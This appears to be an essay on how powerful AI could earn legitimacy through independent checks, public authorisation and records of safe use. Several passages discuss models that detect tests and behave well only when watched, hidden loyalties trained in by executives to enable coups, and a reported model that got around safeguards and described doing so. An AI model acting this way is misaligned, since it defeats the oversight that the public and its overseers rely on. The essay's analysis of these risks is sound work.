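| Always use it, never check | 4.00 | 3.50 | −0.80 | 3.90 |
| Never use it | 0 | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Always check, and use it only if it was safe last time | 3.90 | 3.50 | −0.18 | 0.39 |
| The same, but check less after repeated safe rounds | 3.95 | 3.50 | −0.18 | 0.39 |
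| The same, but check less after repeated unsafe rounds | 3.90 | 3.50 | −0.13 | 0.39 |

A developer earns more by being unsafe if users never check (3.90 instead of 3.50). Users who check abandon the unsafe system after one round, which cuts the developer's average to 0.39. Being safe earns the developer more once about 11% of users check, if everyone else always uses the system.

But each user does slightly better by relying on others who check than by checking. Bashir and colleagues simulated large populations in which the most successful strategies spread. When the cost of checking was low, all the developers came to offer safe systems. When each check cost 0.5, behaviour cycled, as users stopped checking because systems were safe, developers cut corners, and users became vigilant again. At a cost of 1, most users trusted AI without checking until unsafe systems spread, and then stopped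 using it. When users instead learned by trial and error, some kept checking for longer, and safe conduct survived at higher costs.

Those simulations used a penalty of 0.1, well below the cost of safety, so cheap checking could keep developers acting safely even when penalties were weak. A penalty larger than the cost of safety can do this even if no user checks. Bashir and colleagues recommend both affordable checking and serious penalties. Few people could check a model's alignment themselves, however much they spent, but the researchers also count looking up how a regulator audited a system as checking. An independent assessor could make that easy, and could keep checking after users had lost interest.

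The model leaves out much of what makes alignment hard to check. It penalizes unsafe developers even when no user is checking, so some authority must be detecting them at no cost. It also assumes that checks never miss an unsafe system, though this may matter less than it seems. If each check caught an unsafe system only one time in ten and the other numbers stayed the same, a user who always checked would keep using the system for about 6.5 of the ten rounds on average. Its developer would earn about 2.5 per round, still much less than by being safe.

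So even poor checks can deter a developer that knows it is cutting corners, but not one that wrongly believes its model is aligned and thinks it has nothing to hide. In that case the check has to find the fault, and a one-in-ten chance of finding it is not very reassuring if the fault could cause a catastrophe.

### Who checks the checkers

A sceptic could say that independent checks only move the problem from the developer to the assessor. Citizens who cannot judge a developer may be no better at judging an assessor, and anyone who inspected the assessor would need inspecting too. O'Neill concedes that the question of who guards the guardians has no complete answer.

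A check is worth having if it makes a hidden failure more likely to come out, even if it cannot provide a guarantee, so this regress does not defeat the case for one. Several checkers with opposed interests can do this better than one. The auditor Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of Enron, an American energy company that also paid it large consulting fees. Short sellers, who make money when a company's shares fall, had the opposite interest. Some studied Enron's published accounts and raised doubts months before it collapsed in 2001. Investors only had to believe that short sellers would profit from finding and exposing a fault, not that they were more honest than auditors.

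Goldman's warning about experts who copy one another also applies to checkers. A checker who wants to find a fault is useful because they are likely to look where a friendly checker would not.

Someone who finds a fault can often prove it without asking for the public's trust, for instance by publishing a prompt that makes the model misbehave so that others can try it. An assessor who reports finding no faults needs more trust from the public, because a lazy or dishonest assessor would report the same. Her report is more convincing if a hostile assessor with the same access also found nothing.

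Critics of AI developers are often in a weaker position than Enron's critics, who could use accounts that the law required the company to publish. Critics may also exaggerate, and interests that seem opposed may partly coincide. For example, two competing developers would each like to embarrass the other, but both would lose if the public became afraid of AI in general. And if a model could recognise every known kind of test, its supporters and critics might all miss the same fault.

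### Keeping dangerous details secret

Publishing everything about a powerful model could be dangerous, because criminals could learn how to get around its safeguards and competitors could copy it. Publishing the tests would also make them less useful, since developers could train their models to pass them.

Lazar accepts that other considerations sometimes override publicity, but he thinks secrets are less of an obstacle than they appear. Because the powerful owe their explanation to the political community, they can give it to elected representatives in a secure setting. For example, an army that uses AI should explain its decisions to the representatives of the civilians it protects, but it need not explain them to the enemy. O'Neill's distinction between secrecy and deception supports this solution, since a developer can withhold a dangerous detail without misleading anyone.

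But representatives who learn a secret may be unable to act on it. In March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the American director of national intelligence, whether the National Security Agency collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered that it did not, or at least "not wittingly". Wyden knew from secret briefings that this was untrue, but secrecy rules prevented him from telling the public. The public found out three months later, when Edward Snowden leaked documents about the agency's work.

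People who inspect AI systems in secret therefore need the power to delay a release, or at least to announce that they are not satisfied. They could do so without revealing anything dangerous. They could also publish a list of what they examined and what the developer forbade them to discuss, so that citizens could judge how much to trust their approval.

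## The case for requiring public authorisation even if the AI is safe

Some people think that even if independent inspectors had full access to a powerful AI system and proved it safe, its developer would have no right to put it into general use until the public or its elected representatives had agreed. On this view, the developer is like someone who wants to build a bridge on a neighbour's land and needs the neighbour's permission even if an engineer has certified that the bridge will hold.

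### Why knowing best is not enough

In *Democratic Authority*, the philosopher David Estlund (2007) gave the name "expert/boss fallacy" to the inference that people should rule because they know best. His reply to such experts is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know which operation a patient needs, but the right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most people have never consented to their government, so Estlund looked for another basis for political authority.

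David Estlund proposed that nobody may rule others without a justification that all qualified points of view could accept. Crazy and vicious views do not qualify, so a racist cannot defeat a law by rejecting equality. But a view can qualify even if it is mistaken. If the pope really knew God's will, atheists could still reasonably doubt it, so his being right would not justify forcing Catholic doctrine on them. Similarly, proof that an AI system was safe would remove one reasonable doubt about it, but people could still reasonably disagree about what it should do and who should control it.

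In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), part of a debate with the economist Bryan Caplan, Estlund added that experts may share biases that nobody has yet learned to look for. Caplan replied in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that "because I know best" is a better reason for ruling than "because there are more of us", and that Estlund's test comes close to assuming that democracy is right. The charge of circularity has some force, because Estlund leaves open which views to disqualify, so a developer could claim that its opponents are the unreasonable ones.

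Estlund thinks democratic decisions bind people partly because shared deliberation makes them more likely to be right than a random choice. He points out that a coin flip would also treat all citizens equally, since none of them could influence it, yet nobody would accept laws made that way. He compares democratic decisions to jury verdicts, which people have to respect within limits even when the jury gets it wrong. On this view, if a parliament mistakenly kept a safe AI system off the market, the developer would still have to obey.

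Even if the public would be wrong to refuse an AI system that could cure diseases, that does not seem to entitle developers to release it anyway. Developers could cite another of Estlund's arguments, that a wrongful refusal to consent sometimes has no effect. If a friend who has often helped you needs help cleaning his garage, you would be wrong to refuse, so you are obliged to follow his directions even if you do. However, Estlund applies this only to obligations. Someone who wrongly refuses to lend his car still has a right that nobody takes it. Releasing an AI system that could endanger or restrict people seems more like taking the car if they have not agreed to the release.

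Other philosophers doubt parts of Estlund's case or reach his conclusion differently. *Estlund on Epistocracy* argues that his case does not rule out every form of government by the knowledgeable. *Authority and Expertise* argues that experts can have authority because they make up for other people's unreliability, but only if obeying them does not raise much the same problem. This condition is hard to meet for AI, because people who cannot judge a system may be no better at judging who understands it.

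A developer might answer that it has no authority over people who are free to refuse its product. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, consider an assistant that will not order meat. If its rules coerce anyone, whoever set them is responsible. The owner is not coerced if he can easily buy meat himself or use another assistant, but he might be if everyone had to shop through that one. Steingrüber and Baum therefore suggest keeping several AI systems with different rules available. This would protect users, but as Lazar argued, users cannot consent on behalf of others. A job applicant, for example, cannot choose the employer's software.

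### Imposing risks on other people

In practice nobody can yet prove that a powerful AI system is safe, so releasing one also exposes people to risk. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004) argued that a larger total benefit is not enough to justify exposing people to risk. He imagined a gas leak at a factory. The managers could send in a repairman, who would have a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas and give each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying. On average, 0.9 people would die if they sent the repairman and 10 would die if they released the gas. Hansson thought a rational person might still refuse to send the repairman, because it would be unfair to put so much of the risk on one man.

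Hansson started from a right not to be put at risk by others and asked what could override it. He rejected the idea that everyone exposed must consent, since anyone could then stop everyone else from driving. Demanding that every risk benefit the person exposed to it would also be too strict. People can instead exchange risks, as when two people each live near a factory whose products the other uses. But such a system might leave poor workers with most of the danger and hardly any of the gains. Hansson concluded that a person may be exposed to a risk only as part of "an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage."

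Under Hansson's rule, a developer could not justify endangering people merely by showing that its customers gained more than everyone else lost. The people in danger would need a fair share of the benefits. The rule does not require a vote, since a wise official could in principle arrange a fair system without asking anybody. But people disagree about what is fair, and a developer has a financial interest in the answer, which is a good reason to leave the decision to a legislature.

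The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette puts more weight on consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* says that valid consent in medicine requires that a competent person has received full information, understands it and agrees voluntarily. Shrader-Frechette (2007) argued that American radiation workers lack the information they need to consent. The rules allow exposure that can cause one extra cancer death a year per 400 workers. Because the limits cover each source or type of exposure separately, workers typically do not know their total risk.

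Shrader-Frechette (1993), in *Burying Uncertainty*, opposed the permanent burial of nuclear waste partly because it would endanger future people who could not agree to it. She preferred storage that operators could monitor and undo, on terms negotiated with the host community. She also described a waste site at Maxey Flats, Kentucky, where officials assured citizens that plutonium would take 24,000 years to move half an inch, but it travelled two miles in less than ten years. Citizens who agreed to the site because of that estimate would not have given informed consent.

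People can consent to a danger that nobody fully understands, as patients do when they join a trial of an experimental drug. The public can therefore authorise a system even if its developer is uncertain about its alignment, as long as the developer is open about that uncertainty. But a vote does not mean that those who voted against, or people not yet born, have consented. Authorisation is still a fair way to make a decision that binds everyone, and it is easier to defend if later voters can reverse it.

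### Whom the system obeys

An aligned system might pursue the aims of only a handful of executives. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought describe how a small group could use such a system to seize power. Coup leaders have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and a coup can fail if enough of them refuse. AI systems that replaced these people might never refuse. A head of state could openly demand military systems that obeyed only him. A company's chief executive could secretly train a model to serve her while it appeared to serve everyone, and the model might pass this loyalty on to later models it helped build.

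Independent inspectors might discover a secret loyalty in a model, although a model that detected their tests could hide it. If the loyalty is open, the system is doing what its makers intended, so inspectors who checked only whether it followed its developer's instructions would have to approve it. They can object only after somebody has decided which aims a developer may give a system and whose orders it must refuse.

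The developer should not decide alone whether to deploy powerful AI, but an elected government could also abuse that power. A president with a loyal majority in parliament could authorise AI systems that helped him stay in office after losing an election. That authorisation would fail Estlund's test, because the president's opponents could reasonably reject it. Public authorisation therefore needs constitutional limits and courts able to enforce them.

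### Who writes the rules

Abiri wants an institution the public already recognises to write the most important rules for AI, and wants the public to be able to see that it did. Where the state uses AI, the institution could be a parliament or a government agency that consults the public. For private companies, a regulator could supervise an industry code. One version of his proposal, which he calls public constitutional AI, builds on Anthropic's practice of training models on written principles. A public body would adopt the principles, publish its reasons and revise the principles through public procedures. The principles would set out what the system is for, what it must never do and who may make exceptions.

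Steingrüber and Baum point out that a vote on AI needs rules about who may vote and how, and that somebody has to justify those rules before the vote can justify anything else. Using an existing institution such as a parliament does not solve this problem in theory, but it helps because most citizens already accept parliament's procedures for other laws.

Abiri cites research in China by Fu, Xu and Zhang, who found that people considered policies more legitimate when they had a legal basis, even without independent courts. This held even for online censorship, although signs of fair treatment had a larger effect. Abiri concludes that putting AI under law would probably make people more willing to accept it. But the same result suggests that people may accept a bad policy because it looks lawful, and he warns of "legitimacy-washing", in which companies consult the public without letting it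 change anything. To prevent this, he wants institutions that receive public recommendations to adopt them or explain why they didn't.

Publicly written rules are of little use if the model does not follow them. Abiri suggests auditing models against the public text, but, as with other tests, a model may behave differently if it detects the audit. People who want public authorisation therefore still need independent checks, unless they take the developer's word that it has kept to the terms.

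### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on the dangers of AI, launched the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that this will be done safely and controllably. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and people as far apart politically as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*).

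The ban would cover building superintelligence as well as releasing it, which makes sense if such a system could escape its developer's control before release. The Statement is a demand for authorisation because scientific agreement alone would not be enough to lift the ban. Some signatories emphasise this less. The computer scientist Stuart Russell called the Statement "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures", which describes only its scientific condition.

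The Statement is a single sentence and gives no way to tell whether its conditions have been met. To check for scientific consensus, governments could ask several national academies for separate reports, or survey researchers who have no financial stake in AI companies. They should set the required level of agreement beforehand, so that no one can change it after seeing the result. Scientists would have to agree that developers will build superintelligence safely, not only that safe superintelligence is possible in principle. Whether developers will do so depends on their conduct as well as on the technology.

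Public buy-in could mean that most people like the idea or that they have formally agreed to it. The institute published the Statement with an American poll in which most respondents wanted to wait for scientific agreement, but a poll can only measure opinion. Respondents have not usually heard both sides debate the question, and their answers bind no one. A parliamentary vote after an election in which parties campaigned on the issue would be much better evidence of permission. Since the signatories ask for strong support, a bare majority would probably not satisfy them.

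### Whether the public would decide well

Many voters know little about AI, and a majority can be badly wrong. Large groups can be more reliable than their members, as the Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785. If 10,000 people vote independently on a yes-or-no question and each has a 51% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time, but that falls to about 2% if each has a 49% chance. Estlund does not rely on this theorem because people often share prejudices. Voters who got their views on AI from the same few companies or films would not judge independently either.

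He is still unconvinced that voters who fail quizzes about politics must choose badly. Parents also do poorly when pollsters ask them about raising healthy children, yet many may still make good decisions. The Statement's two conditions also divide the decision sensibly. Scientists would judge whether a system was safe, and the public would judge whether it wanted the system and on what terms. The division is incomplete, because voters who disbelieved the scientists could still reject a safe system out of fear. That would be a real loss, and people who insist on authorisation have to accept that risk.

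### Electricity and the internet

Nobody held a referendum on electricity or the internet, and both have done great good. If their inventors had needed everyone's permission, the result might have been the society Hansson worries about, in which everybody blocks everybody else. But public bodies did authorise parts of both technologies. Britain's Electric Lighting Act of 1882 set up a system for permitting companies to lay cables under public streets. Public money paid for much of the early internet, and in 1992 the US Congress loosened the rules on commercial traffic over a government-funded network.

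These decisions came in small steps, and people could learn from failures because a fire in one power station did not endanger the whole country. The comparison is therefore a good argument against holding a vote on every chatbot, but a weaker one against voting on a system that could cause irreversible harm or that people could not avoid. Abiri similarly reserves public authorship for systems that significantly affect matters such as speech, opportunities or legal decisions.

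### People in other countries

If American voters authorised a system that could cause a global disaster, they would be risking the lives of people in Kenya and Brazil who had no vote. Abiri thinks different countries could add their own rules to a shared model, since they are unlikely to accept a single global settlement. That would work for a model's treatment of political speech, but a Kenyan law cannot protect Kenyans from a disaster that begins in California.

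Requiring every country to agree would give each government a veto, including governments that wanted to sell theirs. A treaty among many countries would be better than one country's decision, although it would still leave some people out. If a parliament cannot speak for foreigners, a private company has even less right to do so. The objection that one country cannot decide for others is therefore a reason to seek wider authorisation, and it does not justify a developer in seeking none.

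### The cost of waiting

If an AI system would save 100,000 lives a year by finding new treatments, about 50,000 people it could have saved would die during a six-month wait for a vote. Shrader-Frechette quotes Thomas Jefferson's remark that "Delay is preferable to error". But she was writing about nuclear waste, which can stay in storage while people decide, whereas sick people may not be able to wait.

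A delay can still save more lives than it loses if people use the time to make the system safer. If a disaster would kill 50 million people, lowering its probability by 0.1 percentage points would save 50,000 lives on average, enough to offset the deaths caused by the six-month delay. But if the system is already known to be safe, a delay can't save lives this way, and people would die so that the public could decide. Defenders of authorisation could point out that doctors must respect a competent patient's refusal of treatment even if he will die without it. But that patient risks only his own life, whereas a cautious majority would also be risking the lives of sick people who wanted the new treatments.

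It is hard to believe that authorisation is worth any number of lives, so its defenders need ways to limit the deaths that requiring it could cause. Parliaments can act within days in an emergency. They could also allow narrow medical tools while withholding permission for more general systems. Hardin reports that leading supporters of the Statement favour controllable tools for specific problems in areas such as health. Allowing these tools would prevent most of the deaths if they could find the same treatments as general systems, but nobody knows whether they could.

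### Parliaments, referendums and citizens' assemblies

Authorising AI through legislation has practical advantages. Members of parliament can question experts, attach conditions and withdraw permission later, and voters can remove those members from office. But people choose a party for its policies on many subjects, so a party's election win is weak evidence that the public supports its position on AI. Companies can also lobby a few hundred politicians more easily than millions of voters.

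A referendum can give a clear answer to a simple question. In 2005 Swiss voters approved a five-year ban on growing genetically modified crops, and parliament has extended it several times since. The question suited a referendum because voters could understand what they were banning and the ban would expire. A referendum would be a poor way to decide what access inspectors should have to an AI system or which faults should stop its release.

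Citizens' assemblies give a small group time to study such details. Organisers choose the members by lot so that the group resembles the population. The members hear from experts and discuss the question before making recommendations. The main weakness is that other citizens have neither elected the members nor heard the same evidence, so they may see no reason to accept the result.

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) ranks democratic processes by how much power they have. At level 0, a company or government decides alone. At level 1, it listens to the public's recommendations but doesn't have to follow them. At level 2, it must carry out the public's decision unless it uses a veto procedure set in advance, and at level 3 it has no veto. At level 4, certain events, such as a plan to release a new model, automatically trigger a binding process. At level 5, the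 public also controls when and how these processes take place. A company could use different levels for different decisions.

Anthropic's 2023 Collective Constitutional AI project is one of the best-known experiments in public input on AI, though it was not a full citizens' assembly. About 1,000 roughly representative Americans went online to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's suggestions. Anthropic removed duplicates, edited the principles slightly and trained a research model on them. It reported that this model showed less social bias than one trained on the company's own principles and performed about as well on other tests. Ovadya and colleagues report that Anthropic later used one of the public's clauses to train a model it released.

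The experiment showed that a developer can turn public suggestions into training material without making the model noticeably worse. But it did not authorise anything, because the participants could not bind Anthropic and the company had not asked them whether it should release a model at all. On the scale of Ovadya and colleagues, the experiment reached about level 1. The power to refuse a release would require at least level 3, or level 2 if the company could use its veto only in rare cases.

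Ireland has shown how a referendum can give an assembly's work more authority by letting everyone else have a say. From late 2016, an assembly of 99 randomly chosen citizens and a chairperson studied the country's constitutional ban on abortion and worked out detailed recommendations for changing it. A parliamentary committee examined the recommendations, the government called a referendum, and in May 2018 about two-thirds of voters chose to remove the ban.

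The Irish process took about a year and a half, but AI companies now release new models every few months. No public process could examine each model at that speed. An assembly and a parliament could instead authorise a class of systems until a set date, under fixed conditions, and leave a regulator to decide whether each new model met them. Citizens would then have chosen the conditions, but they would still have to trust the regulator to apply them.

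## The case for letting a record of safe use earn acceptance

A parliament that sets conditions for a new kind of AI system has to guess how the system will behave once millions of people use it. Some people would rather expand its use gradually, based on results. The developer would first release the system to a few users for tasks where mistakes do little damage, watch what happens and compensate anyone the system harms. If the record stayed good, more people could use the system for more important work, and if it didn't, the developer would have to withdraw it.

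People have accepted other things because they worked, even without being able to explain them. Surgeons began using ether in the 1840s without knowing how it put patients to sleep, and scientists still do not fully understand general anaesthetics. Patients accept them because so many others have woken up safely.

### Rule by the people and rule for the people

The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf made results part of the theory of democracy. According to Frankfurter Hefte's *Interdependent and Bogged Down*, his 1970 book distinguished the legitimacy of "rule by the people" from that of "rule for the people". A decision has input legitimacy if it follows from what the people want, usually because they took part in making it. It has output legitimacy if it serves their interests. An elected government that runs good hospitals has both kinds.

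Democracies leave some important decisions to bodies that voters do not directly control. Scharpf's examples, as Moravcsik and Sangiovanni relate in *On Democracy and “Public Interest” in the EU*, include constitutional courts, central banks, prosecutors and technical agencies. Looking back on his distinction between input and output legitimacy, Scharpf wrote that he would now give output legitimacy priority. In his view, the basic justification for government is that it solves problems that individuals, voluntary cooperation and markets cannot.

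The example of central banks supports AI developers less than they might hope. A legislature gave the central bank its job and can change the terms, but no legislature appointed the developers. Developers that sell their products are also part of a market, so they cannot easily claim to be solving a problem that markets can't solve.

The results also have to be good for the people who live with the system. Scharpf (1998), in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, objected that Lincoln's formula of government by and for the people treats the people as a single body, although their interests may conflict. An AI system could halve the waiting time for most benefit claimants while wrongly turning away many people with rare disabilities. Those people would have no reason to accept it, even though its average results would look excellent.

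Legitimacy that rests on results can also disappear when the results get worse. *Legitimacy Intermediation in the Multilevel European Polity* (Scharpf, 2012) described "the failure of output legitimacy" in Europe's monetary union. By the time of the euro crisis, the countries in trouble could not easily return to their old currencies. Hospitals that had reorganised around an AI system and let go of the staff who used to do its work might find it just as hard to withdraw their acceptance.

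### Releasing a system in stages

OpenAI calls its version of this approach iterative deployment. According to its *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company used to expect a sudden jump to very powerful AI, so it treated early models with great caution. For example, it initially held back GPT-2 because it feared misuse. It now expects steady progress and thinks the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one.

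Developers learn things from a model's use that they would not have guessed. OpenAI's *Language model safety and misuse* reports that people often misused its early models in ways other than those the company had feared most. OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* adds that society needs time to adjust, and that everyone affected should have a significant say in how AI develops. Gradual release gives people time, but they have a say only if somebody with power over the next release has to listen to them.

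In July 2026 OpenAI described how the approach had worked for the model that had failed during limited internal use in ways the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that follows a whole task, because each step of a forbidden plan can look harmless on its own. It then put the model back into a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged the cases they missed to be minor. The company restored limited access and saw no serious evasion in the following weeks.

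OpenAI found the faults while few people were using the model, which is what gradual release is for. But the company also chose the situations, judged how serious the remaining failures were and wrote the account. An outsider who relies on this record still has to trust OpenAI to keep it honestly.

### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue more broadly for learning from use. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations need time to adapt to it. They also think a system will have to perform reliably in less critical work before anyone lets it make important decisions. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they put it in charge of a factory.

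A deceptive system might pass these early trials and misbehave once it had enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor regard this as an important engineering problem that developers can work on before and after release. Developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to detect deception. Defences outside the model, such as financial controls, can limit the damage from any deception that developers miss.

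Narayanan and Kapoor's best example is the self-driving car. Waymo released its cars cautiously and has the best safety results of the four companies they compare. Cruise and Uber took more risks, and both dropped out. Four companies are a small sample, but regulators' power to take away a licence mattered in Cruise's case. In October 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street, and California suspended its driverless permits. The state also said Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Officials who grant more permission as a company's safety record grows therefore need their own way to find out what happened in an accident.

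Car crashes are easy to notice and usually easy to trace to a car. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast them with the harms of social media, where researchers still dispute what the platforms caused. Victims seeking compensation face the same difficulty, because they have to show who caused the harm. Liability also deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a very large firm's failure could be so destructive that its later bankruptcy would be little comfort, but argue that society should avoid depending so heavily on one firm.

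They also object on principle to holding systems back. They argue that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and they consider catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk. This resembles Estlund's test, but it puts the burden of justification on the government instead of the developer. But the belief that a system is safe enough to release can be just as controversial, and the people the system might harm can reasonably reject that belief too.

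Narayanan and Kapoor have since clarified their position without abandoning it. In May 2026 they stressed in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that slow adoption does not protect anyone from attackers, who can use a new model at once. They still wanted stronger justification for restrictions that come before any harm, but they considered voluntary evaluations before release a fairly mild measure that could give defenders time to prepare. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said their framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with past patterns, for instance because AI systems start to improve themselves.

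*AI is not normal technology*, a critical reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, disputes their predictions that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting or persuasion. Their confidence that people can stay in control depends partly on those predictions. A system much better than its supervisors at persuasion might talk them into extending its permission early.

Organisations also sometimes deploy a system before it has a record of safe use. Narayanan reports that the reliability of AI agents rose by only five or ten percentage points over roughly two years in which their capability rose sharply, yet many companies hastily used agents to automate their work. New York City released a chatbot that told businesses to break the law. These failures were small enough to correct, but they show that someone must make organisations move gradually from minor to important work.

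### How much a clean record rules out

Suppose a system has a fixed probability p of failing on any given day, and what happens on one day does not affect the next. The probability that it gets through N days without failing is (1 − p)^N. If p were large, a long clean record would be very unlikely. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with the record, statisticians often set this probability at 5%:

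(1 − p)^N = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives N × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/N. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, and the result is called the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without that complication can be 95% confident only that its rate is below about 3%.

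An AI system that ran for 10,000 days without a failure could still have a daily failure rate of 3/10,000, or 0.03%. That sounds tiny, but over a year it adds up:

1 − (1 − 0.0003)^365 ≈ 0.10

More than 27 years without a failure would be compatible with a 10% chance of failure in the next year. Lowering the upper bound to 1% a year would take about 300 years without a failure. Most people would not need that much evidence for a system that sorts their email, but they might want more for one that could cut off a country's electricity.

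A developer could collect 300 years of use in less than four months by running 1,000 copies of a system. This only works if the copies fail independently, but copies of one model have the same faults, so a situation that none of them has met might make them all fail on the same day. A fault that takes a year to appear would also stay hidden for those four months, however many copies were running.

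The upper bound can also be too pessimistic, because a system that never fails produces a clean record too. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the pessimism grows when people combine several bounds. Suppose a hospital has used ten systems for the same 1,000 days without a failure. Each has an upper bound of 0.3% a day, and adding these up suggests that at least one of the ten might fail on up to 3% of days. But the group as a whole has also gone 1,000 days without a failure, so its upper bound is 0.3% too.

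In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) recommend combining the record with everything else people know about the risk, since it is "better to be candid than conservative". An engineer assessing a new boiler can draw on a century of experience with similar ones. Someone assessing the risk of misalignment has much less to draw on, and Narayanan and Kapoor point out that experts' estimates of AI risk often differ by orders of magnitude.

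### When a system behaves well because people are watching

The rule of three assumes a constant chance of failure. A misaligned system that could tell when people were watching might never fail during the trial and be very likely to fail afterwards. To judge a system's clean record, people need the likelihood ratio that Goldman applied to experts, which here is how much more probable that record is if the system is aligned than if it is not.

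If 10 of 100 systems are misaligned, a system picked at random has a 10% chance of being misaligned. If misaligned systems always behave well while people watch, all 100 will have clean records. A clean record is then equally likely for aligned and misaligned systems (a likelihood ratio of 1), so a system with a clean record still has a 10% chance of being misaligned.

Now suppose each misaligned system had a 50% chance of giving itself away during the trial. On average, 5 misaligned systems and 90 aligned ones would finish with clean records. The likelihood ratio is 2, and the chance of misalignment falls to 5 in 95, or about 5.3%. If the trial would have exposed 99% of misaligned systems, the chance would fall to about 0.1%. (These figures assume that aligned systems never fail. If they sometimes did, a clean record would be slightly weaker evidence.)

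A second clean year might help less than the first. If each of the 5 remaining misaligned systems had a new 50% chance of being detected, the figure would fall again, from 5.3% to about 2.7%. But those systems may have got through the first year because they could recognise surveillance. In that case they would get through later years too, and the figure would stay at 5.3% however long the clean record became.

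People who agree about how long a system has run safely can still disagree about how strongly that record shows it is safe. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect dangerous systems to usually reveal their faults early, while someone who worries about deception would expect the most dangerous ones to hide them. Researchers could narrow the disagreement by training models to hide a fault and measuring how often ordinary use reveals it, although a fault that nobody planted might be harder to spot.

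Models may think they are being tested even in ordinary use. In Hsu and Arnesen's study, models sometimes mentioned being tested while doing real work. If a model behaved well on some days only because it thought it was being tested, those days are weak evidence of how it would behave otherwise.

### New models and higher stakes

The record of safe use starts over with each new model, so frequent releases keep every record short. Experience with an earlier model is still relevant, because the same company may have built both in similar ways. But OpenAI describes lessons from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for future systems.

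One could treat each model as a single trial of the developer's methods. Suppose a developer had released ten models and none had turned out to have a serious hidden fault. The approximation 3/N would be too rough for so few trials, but by the original equation, this record would be compatible with methods that produce a seriously faulty model up to about 26% of the time. This bound also assumes that the eleventh model resembles the first ten, but developers usually want it to be more capable.

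A system may also fail when its work changes. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool that the company Epic made to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own checks but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which could not help warn doctors about patients they had not yet diagnosed. Its earlier good results came from conditions that no longer applied, not from any deception by the tool.

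Higher stakes could cause a deceptive system to behave differently. A club treasurer who has looked after £200 honestly for years may be honest, or may think £200 is not worth stealing. If the club inherits £1 million, his record gives members little evidence about whether he will steal it. Similarly, if a model has only drafted letters, nobody has seen what it would do with control of a bank's payments.

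### When small failures come first

Defenders of gradual release can reply that large failures rarely come without warning. A model willing to break rules for an important goal will probably break some for an unimportant one, and its developer can stop it then. OpenAI's long-running model fits this description. In one case it openly described in its comments how it was getting around a safeguard.

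A record of safe use is a good argument for accepting a model if small and large failures have the same cause. A model that forgets its instructions during long tasks will do so whether the task is trivial or dangerous, so people who use it for trivial tasks will learn something about how it would behave in dangerous ones. The same is true of a model that misbehaves on purpose but is bad at judging when it could get away with it.

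Small failures are much less informative about large ones with different causes. On 20 April 2010, managers from BP and Transocean visited the oil rig Deepwater Horizon, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that kept anyone off work. That evening the well blew out, and 11 people died. The crew had learned to avoid falls and crushed fingers, which have different causes from a blowout. Likewise, a chatbot that has stopped insulting its users might still help somebody break into a power station.

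Correcting small failures can also make them less useful as warnings. If a developer trains a model to stop doing whatever its monitors detect, the model may learn to behave properly, or it may learn to avoid only the misbehavior they can detect. Either would improve its record. The developer could check which happened by keeping some monitors out of training and seeing whether they also detect fewer problems.

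Even an informative failure helps only if somebody notices it, reports it and acts before a worse one happens. A developer that has promised investors a wider release has reasons to call a failure minor. Officials could reduce this temptation by deciding in advance which failures will stop a system from moving to the next stage, as the organisers of a drug trial decide beforehand when they will end it early. It is harder to decide in advance how far one visible failure should lower people's trust.

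Gradual release is safest when each stage allows only slightly more damage than the one before, so that the first failure at any stage is bearable. Self-driving cars can be released this way, starting on a few quiet streets. This is harder for a general-purpose model that could copy itself or attack other computers, because its first serious failure might do damage far beyond the task its users gave it.

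## Whether one visible failure destroys trust

Officials can decide in advance which failures will halt the release of an AI system without being able to control how the public reacts to a failure. If a single accident can destroy years of trust, a clean record is a fragile basis for public acceptance, and developers have a strong motive to hide accidents.

### Slovic's nuclear plant

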